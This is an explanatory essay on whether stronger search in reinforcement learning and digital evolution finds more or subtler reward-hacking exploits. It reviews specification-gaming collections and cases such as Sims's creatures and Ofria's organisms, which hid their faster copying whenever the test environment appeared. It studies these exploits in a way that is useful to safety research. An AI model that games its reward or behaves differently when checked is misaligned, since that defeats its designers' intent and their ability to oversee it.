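# Did stronger search find more or subtler exploits in classical reinforcement learning and evolution?

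## What "stronger search" and "more or subtler exploits" mean

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, usually a game or a simulation, and receives a numerical reward. It then adjusts its policy (the rule, often a neural network, by which it chooses actions) to increase the total reward. An evolutionary algorithm scores a population of candidate designs with a fitness function, copies the best scorers with random changes, and repeats. Both methods are forms of search because they try many behaviours or designs and keep those that score well.

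The search maximises a reward or fitness score that the designers write down. This score is usually a proxy objective that stands in for their true objective, what they care about. An exploit is behaviour that scores well on the proxy through a flaw in the proxy or the environment, against the designers' intent.

Suppose engineers simulate a cart that loads parcels onto a truck. Counting loaded parcels is awkward, so they put a scanner at the truck's door and give the agent one point whenever a parcel passes it. In a simulated hour, a clumsy cart loads 10 parcels and scores 10. A cart that exploits the scanner by pushing a single parcel back and forth past it scores 40 and loads nothing. A cart with a well-planned route loads 60 and scores 60.

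Researchers call such exploits reward hacking or specification gaming. In *Specification gaming*, a 2020 post from the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define specification gaming as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Krakovna's earlier introduction to a public list of cases, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, limits the term to clear hacks and excludes solutions that are merely poor. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues also place surprising solutions on a spectrum from unwanted tricks to welcome inventions, and acknowledge that nobody has an objective way to tell the two apart.

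*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse and colleagues, 2022) mathematically defines a proxy as unhackable if raising the expected proxy score can never lower the expected true score. The scanner fails this test, because switching from clumsy loading to shuttling raises the score from 10 to 40 and cuts the number of loaded parcels from 10 to zero. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) summarises the 2022 paper's main result as showing that no non-trivial proxy is guaranteed to be unhackable, whatever the environment and the true objective. Designers should therefore expect flaws, but the result doesn't establish which ones a given search will reach.

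### What makes a search stronger

Search strength means how much and how well a method searches. It has at least five aspects, and changing one often changes another.

Run length depends on the unit used to count it, even though it looks like the simplest measure of search strength. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023), a guide to running experiments, describes one agent that explores for 9,999 steps in its first episode and another that reaches the goal in 100. The two have trained equally long if training is counted in episodes.

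Population size (in evolution) and batch size (in reinforcement learning) set how many candidates or how much experience the method considers before each update. Here too, the total amount of experience can change unnoticed. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) compares training with one copy of the agent gathering experience to training with ten, for the same number of learning steps. With ten copies, the score on the game Asterix rose from 28,015 to 274,491, but together they had played about six times as much as the single copy.

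The choice of algorithm can decide whether a behaviour appears at all. In the game Asteroids, Toromanoff and colleagues found that one algorithm learned to play indefinitely in all five of its runs, while a closely related algorithm did so in none. A larger policy network can also represent behaviours that a smaller one cannot, however long the smaller one trains.

Self-play, in which agents train against copies or earlier versions of themselves, is the least clear case of stronger search because an opponent is part of an agent's environment. When the opponent improves, the search gets stronger and the environment changes at the same time.

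### More exploits and subtler exploits

"More" can mean that a larger share of runs end in an exploit. The engineers could measure this by training the cart 100 times from different random starts and counting how many final policies shuttle. "More" can also mean a larger number of distinct exploits across those runs, or a larger gap between the proxy score and the true objective.

One of these measures can change while the others stay the same. If every run already ends in shuttling, a better algorithm may find a faster shuttle worth 55 points. The gap then grows from 40 to 55, while the share of runs stays at 100% and the number of distinct exploits stays at one. The gap can even widen while the designers get more of what they want. A cart that loads 20 parcels and scans each twice has a gap of 20, yet it loads twice as many parcels as the clumsy honest cart. For this reason, Karwowski and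 colleagues instead measure a loss, which is how far the true reward ends up below the best level it reached as optimisation of the proxy increased.

Any count of exploits also depends on who or what labels them. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, report hacking as a percentage of 15,247 episodes in 15 environments. Experts labelled 2,156 of these episodes, and the team's own detectors labelled the other 13,091, which Shihab and colleagues acknowledge is circular. The detectors had a precision of 78.4% on the expert-labelled set, so roughly one flag in five was a false alarm. One of the detectors flags unusually high scores. A detector of that kind could flag more hacking under stronger search simply because stronger agents play better.

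A "subtler" exploit may be harder to reach by chance or harder for people to notice. Suppose a sequence of thirty exact moves makes the scanner's counter jump to its maximum. Random trial would almost never produce this exploit, but anyone who glanced at the score would see it at once. If a cart instead got every tenth parcel counted twice by slowing down slightly at the door, nearly any search would find the exploit, but it could go unnoticed for months. Stronger search directly affects whether the first kind is found, while its effect on the second depends on how closely people are looking. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda by Amodei and colleagues, warned that reward hacks often go undetected inside larger systems.

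### Three expectations

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt expect exploitation to grow with the resources behind the search. In their 2022 experiments, more capable agents often earned higher proxy reward and lower true reward. Papers on language models now present this claim as settled background. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), for example, cites their work for it.

Older statements of the idea are looser. Amodei and colleagues wrote that reward hacking is "likely to become more common as agents and environments increase in complexity". This combines the complexity of the agent with that of the environment. A more complex environment may contain more flaws, just as longer programs contain more bugs, so exploits could become more common even if the search stayed the same. Their separate argument about search, which they discuss under the name of Goodhart's law, is that a measure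 that tracks the designers' goal under ordinary conditions may stop tracking it under strong optimisation. Their example is a cleaning robot that is rewarded for the amount of bleach it uses and ends up pouring bleach down the drain.

Krakovna and colleagues keep the environment fixed in their version. They write that if the specification is slightly flawed, a very good algorithm might find an intricate unintended solution "even if a poorer algorithm would not be able to find this solution". They present this only as a possibility, and it concerns exploits that are hard to reach. They conclude that correct specification can matter more as algorithms improve.

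Researchers in evolutionary computation have reason to expect a different result. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of first-hand anecdotes, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) observe that it is "often functionally simpler for evolution to exploit loopholes" than to achieve the desired outcome. They do not draw a conclusion about search strength, but their observation suggests that if the loophole is the easy part, a weak search will find it, and extra strength will mostly help with the intended task.

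The record may also be too confounded to support either expectation. Shihab and colleagues come close to this view for classical agents when they describe existing work as mostly theory or anecdote. For language models, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, explicitly declines to infer a general effect of scale from differences between models, since the models also differ in training, prompting and architecture. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) similarly distinguishes the strong evidence that specification gaming happens from the open question of how extreme it will become. Newer results are also mixed. In *SpecBench* (2026), a test of coding agents, stronger models had smaller reward-hacking gaps, though the gap was never zero.

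### Finding an exploit and keeping it

A simple model shows how the first two expectations could both be right, in different environments. If search is a series of independent trials, each of which finds a particular exploit with probability *p*, the chance of finding it at least once in *n* trials is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance per trial | Found within 100,000 trials | Found within 10 million trials |
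|---|---|---|
| One in a hundred | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| One in a million | 9.5% | 99.995% |
| One in a trillion | 0.00001% | 0.001% |

A hundredfold increase in search greatly changes the result in the middle row but makes no practical difference in the other two. Lehman and colleagues' remark describes an environment whose exploits belong in the top row, while Krakovna and colleagues are concerned with the middle row. Stronger search matters most when the number of trials is near 1/*p*, and designers seldom know *p* in advance.

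After a search finds an exploit, it keeps it only if the exploit outscores everything else the search has found. The cart example can illustrate three outcomes.

Suppose clumsy loading (10 points) is easy to find, shuttling (40 points) is a one-in-a-million discovery, and the 60-parcel route is out of reach. About 10 runs in 100 end in shuttling with the smaller budget and practically all do with the larger one, so stronger search has increased exploitation.

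If shuttling is a one-in-a-hundred discovery and neither search budget is large enough to find the good route, every run ends in shuttling regardless of budget.

If shuttling is instead easy to find and the 60-parcel route is the one-in-a-million discovery, about 90% of runs with 100,000 trials end in shuttling. With the stronger search of 10 million trials, almost none do, because nearly every run has found the 60-parcel route, which loads parcels as intended and scores higher than the shuttling exploit.

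Toromanoff and colleagues documented behaviour that may belong to this last kind. In the game Bank Heist, bonuses reappear whenever the player changes level, and the agent learned to collect the same bonus repeatedly until time ran out. It found this loop quickly, stayed in it throughout training and never reached a good score. They saw similar behaviour in four other games. Strictly, the loop is just a poor solution, since it does badly even on the game's own points, and better exploration could plausibly get past it. Their Bowling agent, by contrast, was trained with every reward capped at 1, so a perfect game worth 300 points earned no more than a single small gain. The agent learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one by one, which was the best available play under the altered reward, so more search would only have perfected it.

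The model's numbers should not be applied to actual systems, because the model treats trials as independent, while in real search later trials depend on earlier ones. Each new candidate in an evolutionary run descends from earlier candidates. Patterson and colleagues point out that a reinforcement learning agent generates its own training data, whose quality depends on what the agent has already learned. If half of an exploit already earns some reward, the search can find the whole exploit far faster than independent sampling would. The dependence can also make new exploits harder to find. Amodei and colleagues note that an agent that has found an easy way to get high reward will tend to keep using it, so later trials may all be small variations on the same exploit. In the model, ten short runs are as good as one run ten times as long. In practice, the long run may spend nine tenths of its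 time in a loop like the one in Bank Heist, while ten short runs that each start afresh have ten chances to avoid it.

### What a controlled comparison requires

A controlled comparison changes one aspect of search strength, holds the environment and the proxy objective fixed, and reports every run. Patterson and colleagues separate demonstrations, which show what a system can do, from scientific studies, which test a hypothesis and control for confounding effects. An exploit from a large training run is a demonstration. It shows that the exploit was reachable, but not whether a smaller run would have missed it.

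A small number of runs can easily miss a rare exploit. A researcher who trains five agents has about a 61% chance of missing the exploit that turns up in 9.5% of runs; with thirty agents, the chance falls to 5%. If the exploit is absent from five runs of the weak search but appears in a run of the strong one, the difference may be due to chance. Repeating runs takes a long time, though. One Atari agent took Toromanoff and colleagues nearly a week to train, and they had time for five runs on only 14 of their 61 games.

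The weaker algorithm in the comparison also needs a fair test. Patterson and colleagues show that DQN, a standard algorithm, did badly on a simulated lunar landing with settings from another task, and much better after retuning. In a study of exploits, a badly tuned algorithm may appear to exploit less only because it has learned very little. They recommend trying the same number of settings for each algorithm. Where two algorithms use very different networks, they suggest fixing the size of one network and testing the other at several sizes. The length of the experiment also matters, because shortening it dramatically changes how algorithms rank on the Atari games.

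Researchers must also measure the true objective separately from the proxy, and decide what will count as an exploit before they see the results. *EvalSafetyGap* has a similar list for language models, which adds a check on whether the behaviour persists after someone closes the loophole. That check should come after the comparison, because developers tend to repair a flaw as soon as they notice it. If they do so between the short run and the long one, the stronger search runs in a different environment from the weaker one.

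## What the collected examples can and cannot show

Few of the best-known exploits come from controlled comparisons. Most reached the public as anecdotes, mainly through the paper by Lehman and colleagues on digital evolution (evolution run inside a computer) and Krakovna's public list of specification gaming examples. The compilers set out to record surprising cases, not to measure how often they happen. Lehman and colleagues leave that measurement to future work and suggest surveying practitioners.

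### How a case got in

Lehman and colleagues asked digital evolution mailing lists for anecdotes and received 90 submissions. They chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection, and everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author. The organisers selected for surprise, and many surprises aren't exploits. Two of the paper's four categories cover exploits, one for badly chosen fitness functions and one for bugs in simulators or hardware. The other two cover legitimate solutions that went beyond what the researchers expected, and resemblances to biology. Of the 27 stories with their own headings, 11 are in the exploit categories. Neither 32 out of 90 nor 11 out of 27 measures how often exploits occur.

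Krakovna posted the other list in April 2018 with 30 entries. It merged several older lists and invited readers to submit more cases through a form. By April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues counted around 60. One of the older lists is in Gwern Branwen's essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, which describes its examples as ones "I have found or recall". Cases did not need a published paper to qualify, and Krakovna's sources include a tweet about a robot vacuum cleaner, a comment on the forum Hacker News, a bug report and several YouTube videos.

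The two collections also overlap, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it looks. Krakovna credits 14 entries to Lehman and colleagues, and three more appear in both collections under other credits.

### The count by year

An undated copy of Krakovna's list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries, the newest from 2021. Here they are grouped by the year of the cited source and by method. The "Other" category includes the game-playing program PlayFun, the 1980s discovery program Eurisko and one language model.

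| Year of source | Evolution | Reinforcement learning | Other | Total | Entries linking to a video or picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983–2008 | 11 | 3 | 2 | 16 | 3 |
| 2013–2016 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 12 | 5 |
| 2017–2019 | 7 | 23 | 2 | 32 | 19 |
| 2021 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No year given | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 29 | 8 | 62 | 28 |

Entries per year rose from 3 in 2013–2016 to almost 11 in 2017–2019. Algorithms and hardware improved over the same period, but this overlap does not establish that stronger search caused the rise. Branwen does expect such an effect, and writes that when the reward function is wrong, a better algorithm does more harm "because the reward hacking scales".

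The details of the count give reasons for doubt. Nearly all the growth is in reinforcement learning, while evolution has seven entries in each period. Entries are also dated by their sources, which can be much later than the exploits. One of the 15 entries for 2018 is a tic-tac-toe player from a 1997 university class, dated 2018 because Krakovna cites Lehman and colleagues' paper for it. An entry also does not always represent one exploit. A hide-and-seek experiment with four exploits has one entry, while a 2018 paper on learned rewards has three.

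After 2019 the number of entries drops sharply, with none for 2020 and one for 2021, probably because contributors had turned their attention to newer systems. If the earlier rise in entries meant that exploitation was growing, this drop would mean that it had nearly disappeared, which is hard to believe. A later copy of the list, filed under the heading *Goal Misgeneralisation*, suggests the shift in attention. It has 69 entries, the newest from 2023, with nine added since the earlier copy and two removed. Of the nine new entries, six concern language models, one an image generator, one a program that designs molecules, and only one a classical reinforcement learning agent, a simulated walker that moves on one leg.

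The number of new entries per year can rise even if exploitation does not become more common. The expected number is *N* × *q* × *r*, where *N* is the number of experiments that people run in a year, *q* is the share that produce an exploit, and *r* is the chance that someone notices the exploit, reports it and gets it onto the list. Only *q* bears on whether exploitation became more common. New entries rose from 3 to almost 11 a year, a factor of about 3.6. If *N* doubled and *r* rose by 80%, entries would grow by the same factor with no change in *q*. Nobody recorded *N* or *r*, but the number of researchers and papers grew considerably over these years, and Krakovna's submission form gave people a new reason to report.

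The stories rarely include rates. Lehman and colleagues report that one experiment on jumping "occasionally" produced tall creatures that scored well without moving, and that robots in a video game "consistently" evolved a way to climb walls, but neither word can be converted into a percentage. They also judge that a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and what they did select is probably the most common kind of surprise in their field. They are experienced practitioners and may well be right, but they don't have a count of the experiments in which nothing odd happened.

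Counts out of a known total do exist for the related question of how often reward functions are flawed. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications, including every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they could find at the leading robotics and machine learning venues. In 13 of the 19, they were confident that the reward function included hints about how to drive as well as measures of the outcome. They found flaws in nearly all the reward functions. This is a much better basis for saying "most" than any list of anecdotes, but the review didn't count how many of those flaws an agent exploited. It also deliberately assessed the rewards independently of the algorithm, so it can't show whether stronger search made a difference.

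### What else changed

Later environments were often more complex. Krakovna and colleagues argue that as tasks become too complex for designers to consider every detail, designers are more likely to build in false assumptions. A reward for driving, for example, has to balance progress, collisions, traffic law, fuel, comfort and the interests of people outside the car. In one paper reviewed by Knox and colleagues, the reward function penalised lane changes, a flaw present before any search began that would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Shihab and colleagues varied properties of the reward function and report that its density and its alignment with the true objective significantly affected how often hacking occurred. More complex environments therefore probably inflate the later counts and make stronger search look more prone to exploits than it is. But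 they can't explain every late entry, because some come from old Atari games.

People also got better at seeing what their agents were doing. A score alone can hide an exploit. In another jumping experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, the researcher watched the creatures and found that an apparent improvement of nearly tenfold came from somersaulting. Lehman and colleagues advise practitioners to visualise solutions regularly. On Krakovna's list, 3 of the 16 entries up to 2008 link to a video or picture, compared with 19 of the 32 from 2017–2019. Some of this difference may be because old footage is hard to find. Still, easy recording makes an exploit easier to catch and much easier to share, which again raises the later counts. It helps much less when a policy looks competent than when its behaviour looks strange on screen.

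Reporting an exploit became more worthwhile too. Lehman and colleagues write that their field's surprises had stayed out of the literature because surprise is subjective, the incidents were usually beside the point of the research, and papers by convention present the final successful experiments as if they were the only ones. Their project offered co-authorship for the kind of story that researchers had previously told over drinks or in talks. Krakovna's list drew press coverage, including Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed The System* (2018). According to a comment under *Specification gaming examples in AI*, recent attention had brought a number of new submissions, so the list grew partly because it was popular. Lehman and colleagues also acknowledge that older cases disappear when researchers retire and take their anecdotes with them. Increased reporting and the loss of older cases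 both tilt the record towards recent years.

Silent fixes could lead the published record to associate exploits with long runs even if most of them occurred in short ones. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), surveyed 24 expert practitioners, of whom 92% had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. Some of the discarded versions presumably had exploits, and a finished paper normally describes only the version that worked. This removes cases from every period, but probably the easily found ones first. An exploit that appears in a ten-minute test run is easy to fix and soon forgotten, while one that takes a week of training to reach may not appear until the main experiment, where it is harder to ignore.

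Trial and error also complicates comparisons between algorithms. Booth and colleagues asked 30 experts to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward function for a small grid world. The agent had to eat as often as possible but could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Even in this simple task, 53% of the experts wrote rewards whose best policy differed significantly from what they intended. And 68% overfitted the reward to their chosen algorithm or settings, meaning that a different reward would have worked better across a wider range of algorithms and settings. Designers who tune a reward by watching one algorithm remove the problems they see with that algorithm. If a newer algorithm then exploits the same reward, the cause may be that it is stronger, or just that nobody had debugged the reward against it.

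Krakovna's rule of listing only clear hacks may further bias the collection toward stronger search. When a weak search finds half of a loophole, the agent often looks as if it has learned badly, whereas a stronger search that finds the whole loophole produces an unmistakable hack. Krakovna could therefore list the stronger agent and leave out the weaker one even when both are responding to the same flaw. The rule is not strict in practice, since one entry is an Atari agent from Toromanoff and colleagues' experiments that stays on the first floor and repeatedly kills the same enemy for a small reward.

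So far every bias with a clear direction exaggerates the link between exploits and later or stronger search. Unnoticed exploits make that link look weaker. If stronger search tends to find behaviour that looks right but is wrong, the collections will miss the cases that would show it. Some hidden exploits were found, such as a neural network that turned aerial photographs into street maps and hid information in the maps where people couldn't see it, but only because someone had a reason to analyse the output. On game benchmarks, researchers may have no such reason, and an exploit can then be recorded as an excellent score. As Krakovna and colleagues point out, researchers who only want to know whether an algorithm can maximise the score needn't care whether it used a loophole.

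Nobody knows how large any of these effects is, so they cannot be subtracted from the count. The number of examples on Krakovna's list could have risen whether exploitation became more common, stayed the same or became rarer.

### What the collections do establish

None of this undermines the claim that exploits happen, which needs only sound cases, however selectively they were collected. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent introduction to the field, cites the list for this purpose, as a record of "dozens of real cases" in robotics, simulation and reinforcement learning. The sources in the earlier copy date from 1983 to 2021, and the methods include evolution, reinforcement learning and planning with learned models, so blaming one algorithm or one careless laboratory can't explain all the cases.

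Sourcing matters because AI folklore can be wrong. Branwen's essay is mainly about a story in which a neural network, supposedly trained to spot tanks in photographs, learned to recognise the weather or time of day instead. Branwen collected versions going back to 1992 and found that they disagree on almost every detail, including the country, the decade and what the network learned instead. None leads to a primary source. The most likely origin is a question the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a talk in the 1960s, which people later retold as something that had happened. Lehman and colleagues got their examples from the people involved, and Krakovna gives a source for every entry, though a tweet is weaker evidence than a paper with code.

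A defender of the collections can also argue that they are biased towards amusing exploits, which don't have to come from a powerful search. The lists support this, since they include the 1997 class project, the vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards because it had no bumper sensors on its back, and amateur simulations on YouTube. Lehman and colleagues report that suspiciously perfect solutions appeared almost at once in the evolution of a brake for landing aircraft. Such cases show that some exploits need very little search.

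The collected examples provide limited evidence that stronger search finds more or subtler exploits. Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising examples, and an intricate exploit is more likely to surprise its designer than an obvious one, so their selection may have favoured stronger search. More importantly, the collections rarely compare a strong search with a weaker one in the same environment, so they can seldom show that the weaker one would have missed an exploit.

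## Evolved creatures, circuits and digital organisms

When nobody has compared a weak search with a strong one, the next best evidence is when the exploit appeared. An exploit that appears in the first few generations (rounds of scoring and copying) needed little search, while a shorter run would probably have missed one that appears only after thousands of generations. Lehman and colleagues rarely report when an exploit appeared, but they often report what the researchers had just changed. In several cases, that change explains the exploit better than any increase in search does.

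### Early exploits

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software for the system that stops aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable, and the software sets the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. Feldt expected to wait many generations for a good solution, but nearly perfect ones appeared almost immediately, even for simulated heavy bombers. Lehman and colleagues don't give the number of generations. The winning programs applied a force too large for the simulator to store. The stored number rolled over, like an odometer that returns to zero after its highest reading, and the simulator sometimes computed a force of zero. Zero force meant no stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot, so the program received a perfect score.

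Many different violent settings could presumably trigger the overflow, while smooth braking needs a carefully chosen one, which would explain why evolution found the exploit so quickly. The speed also made Feldt suspicious, because he knew the problem was supposed to be hard. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm and then suspected the simulator.

Karl Sims ran into an easy exploit in his first attempts to evolve walking creatures, for work he published in 1994. The creatures had bodies of connected blocks and small neural networks that moved their joints, and both evolved together. Sims scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some adding a somersault to travel further, rather than the limbs or snake-like motion he had hoped for. When a uniform pole 10 metres tall topples, its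 centre moves about 5 metres horizontally, so it averages half a metre per second without using any joints. A slightly taller pole does slightly better, so selection could reach the exploit in small steps.

Sims typically bred populations of 300 for 50 to 100 generations, or at most 30,000 creature tests per run. The longest of these runs took about three hours on a 32-processor parallel computer. Nobody recorded the generation in which falling over first appeared, and the early failed runs may have differed in size from the later ones, but a few tens of thousands of tests were probably enough to produce it. Sims fixed the measure by first letting each body settle, with its muscles and the ground's friction switched off, and starting the scoring only after its centre of mass stopped sinking.

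An experiment by Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici helps explain why a search can arrive at an odd solution so soon. They evolved the connections between two light sensors and two wheel motors on small physical robots, to see whether evolution would find a well-known design in which each sensor drives the opposite wheel and the robot steers towards the light. Many of the evolved robots reached the light in other ways, such as backing into it or travelling in a series of eccentric spins. When Watson and Ficici analysed the space of possible connections, they found that spinning occupies an extremely large part of it, while the classic design, which needs a delicate balance, occupies a tiny part.

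The robots did what Watson and Ficici wanted, so spinning was not an exploit. But an exploit that filled as much of the search space would be about as likely to turn up in each trial, and almost any search would find it early. Besides filling much of the search space, the spinners kept working at high motor speeds, coped better with differences between individual robots and got stuck in corners less often, so a longer search would have been unlikely to abandon them.

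### How the physics exploits worked

Sims's swimming creatures took advantage of the way his first simulator advanced time. It used the Euler method, which divides time into short steps, looks at the forces and velocities at the start of each step and treats them as constant until the end. A limb that swings back and forth always overshoots slightly under this rule, and each overshoot adds energy that no muscle supplied. For a weight on an ideal spring, every step multiplies the energy by

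1 + (ωh)²

where *h* is the length of the step and ω is 2π times the number of swings per second.

With a step of one thousandth of a second, a simulated weight on a spring that swings once a second gains about 4% in energy each second, which a researcher could easily overlook. If it swings ten times a second, its energy grows about fiftyfold each second. These figures are illustrative, since a swimming creature is not an ideal spring and water drag removes energy, but they show why the method worked well for ordinary motion and failed for fast motion. The creatures that benefited twitched small body parts very quickly and shot through the water at unrealistic speeds. Here too a search could have advanced gradually, because a slightly faster twitch gains slightly more energy from the error. The simulator that Sims eventually described used a more careful method, which estimates the error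 in each step and shortens the step when necessary.

Sims's jumping creatures relied on a different bug. If a creature brought the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, an error in the collision code threw it into the air. A near miss probably brought no benefit, so this exploit looks harder to reach by small improvements than the twitching was. Lehman and colleagues don't report how many runs produced it or how long it took. None of this was hard to spot on screen. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims still points visitors to a video of outtakes that show "unexpected methods of cheating".

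Nick Cheney's team later evolved soft robots built from many small cells. To save time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, which it treated as more stable. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells. Because cells move further in a longer step, the lowest ones could sink into the ground before the simulator checked for a collision. The simulator then pushed them out with an upward force, and the robots used the energy this added to vibrate across the floor. Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator calculated the time step.

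The vibrating robots seem to be a product of the simulator's design rather than of stronger search, even though computers became far faster between Sims's work and Cheney's. The behavior depended on a rule that linked the time step to the number of cells, and a search of any strength can only use that rule in a simulator that has it. Two decades of faster computers had also not obviously made evolved bodies more elaborate. *Unshackling Evolution* (Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues, 2013) describes a field that seemed to have hit a "complexity ceiling" since Sims.

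Studies throughout this line of research use different simulators. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies* covers several projects that reproduced Sims's results on standard PCs instead of his parallel computer, and warns about deficiencies in the off-the-shelf physics engines that such projects can use. Comparing an old creature with a new one therefore usually means comparing two sets of simulator bugs as well as two searches.

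### What followed a repair

Peter Krčah's jumping creatures, bred on a different platform from Sims's, show how fixing one exploit can create the next. Krčah first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most results were reasonable creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground, but a few were tall towers whose centre of gravity was high from the start. Krčah then scored creatures by the height reached by the block that had begun closest to the ground, so a static tower would score nothing.

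The new winners had a few heavy blocks on top of a long, thin pole. Each kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot into the air. The score was based on the foot's height, which depended mostly on the length of the pole. This somersault appeared to be a nearly tenfold improvement until Krčah watched it.

The somersault is more intricate than standing still, but it would have gained nothing under the first measure, because toppling lowers the centre of gravity. Running evolution for longer under that measure would not have favoured it. The second measure rewarded the somersault because it fixed in advance which block's height counted. Sims had scored jumps by the height of a creature's lowest part. If the simulator checks at every moment which part is lowest, a toppling pole scores little, since its head is near the ground while its foot is in the air.

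William Punch's work with a group of physicists followed a similar course, perhaps for a different reason. The physicists had a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms, and Punch used evolution to search for low-energy arrangements, hoping to find a new structure like the buckyball (a hollow cage of carbon atoms). The search returned an arrangement with all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists patched the model to forbid this, but the next search returned low-energy results that broke another physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

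The second flaw may have been in the model from the start, but gone unexploited because the first exploit scored better. Once the physicists ruled out the first exploit, the same amount of search could have settled on the second. Lehman and colleagues describe the second exploit in enough detail to show that it was different from the first, but not that it was subtler.

Charles Ofria's experiment is the best candidate for a case in which exploits became harder to notice. His organisms were small self-copying programs that competed inside a computer. They could copy themselves faster by performing certain tasks. Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand frequent mutations, so he tried to prevent any improvement in copying speed. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than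 its parent.

This kept copying rates constant for a while, but they later began to rise again. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when those inputs appeared. They looked harmless in the test but copied themselves faster than their ancestors in the main environment.

Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the main one. This helped, but copying rates kept rising, because organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time. If an organism performs such a task with probability *p*, it passes the test with probability 1 − *p*. If it then gains speed in proportion to *p*, its expected advantage is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest when *p* is one half. The advantage is zero if the organism always performs the task, because it always fails the test,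 or if it never does, because it gains no speed. The real system was more complicated, but the formula shows why a random test did not remove the incentive. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting, as the experiment ran, any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

The first exploit in this story appeared during a run in which nobody is known to have changed anything, after a period when the test worked. An experiment that stopped during that period would have found no exploit, so run length does seem to have mattered, although Lehman and colleagues give neither the number of generations nor the number of runs. The second exploit appeared after Ofria had changed the test and more evolution had taken place. His test had removed every organism that showed its speed, which selected directly for organisms whose speed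 did not show. That selection is enough to explain the subtler exploit without any increase in search strength.

Repairs do not always lead to new exploits. After Sims fixed his simulator, his creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed its physics. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn which objects were food and which were poison. Food and poison always alternated, so the best networks ignored the object in front of them and treated it as the opposite of the last one. The problem went away once the team randomised the order. A chain of repairs and new exploits makes a better story than a repair that works, so such chains are probably overrepresented among the published anecdotes.

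### What a long run can reach

Adrian Thompson's circuit is the only case in this group with a precise and large generation count. Thompson evolved the connections on a reconfigurable chip so that it could tell a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one. After 5,000 generations the circuit did this perfectly, but it worked only at his laboratory's temperature and relied on manufacturing peculiarities of that chip. When he disabled elements not connected to the main circuit, its performance got worse, apparently because those elements influenced the rest through electromagnetic coupling. A human designer would be unlikely to think of using this effect.

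Whether that is an exploit depends on what Thompson wanted. If he wanted a design that engineers could copy onto other chips, the circuit exploited a flaw in the fitness test, which used one chip at one temperature. If he wanted this chip to separate the two signals, the circuit did its job, and its use of electromagnetic coupling was a discovery. Lehman and colleagues take the second view and class the circuit as an unexpected but valid solution. That seems the fairer reading of an experiment on what evolution can do with real hardware, though anyone who planned to manufacture the circuit could reasonably disagree.

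Thompson's run of 5,000 generations shows that a long search can reach a solution people would probably never design, but not that the length of the run caused the circuit to depend on the chip's quirks. An unfinished circuit from generation 500 may have relied on those quirks just as heavily while making more mistakes. Finding out would require testing circuits from several stages of the run on other chips and at other temperatures. Comparing Thompson's 5,000 generations with Sims's 100 doesn't answer the question either, because the two searches had different tasks, and Thompson's took place on a chip while Sims's took place in a simulator.

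Moriarty and Miikkulainen could compare a run with earlier ones on the same task, which is rare. They were evolving networks to move a simulated robot arm to a target, and after a change to the simulator, evolution took five times as long as before. The change had accidentally disabled the arm's main motor. The evolved networks compensated by slowly turning the elbow away from the target and whipping it back, so that the whole robot swung round. This was not an exploit, because the arm still reached its target. The bug led to both the strange behaviour and the longer run, since it made the task harder, so the comparison doesn't show that longer search produces stranger behaviour.

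In lens design, an evolutionary search found an exploit that a non-evolutionary algorithm had missed. Researchers using the earlier algorithm had identified two families of solutions as probably the best possible. Christian Gagné's team then evolved a solution that beat them by a factor of two and met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. This fits the idea that a stronger algorithm reaches exploits that a weaker one cannot. But Lehman and colleagues don't report the computing budget or number of runs for either search, so the difference may come from the amount of computation, the settings or luck.

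Anybody who looked at the lens design would notice how thick the lens was, but the flaw in Marc Schoenauer's models of underground rock was less obvious. Schoenauer evolved the models to match the echoes of controlled explosions, and they scored very well on a criterion that geologists normally use. The team was delighted until an expert looked at the layouts and found chaotic piles of rock that nobody with experience of seismic data could accept. Seeing the problem required knowledge of geology, regardless of how much search had gone into the models.

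### Fitter in simulation, worse on real robots

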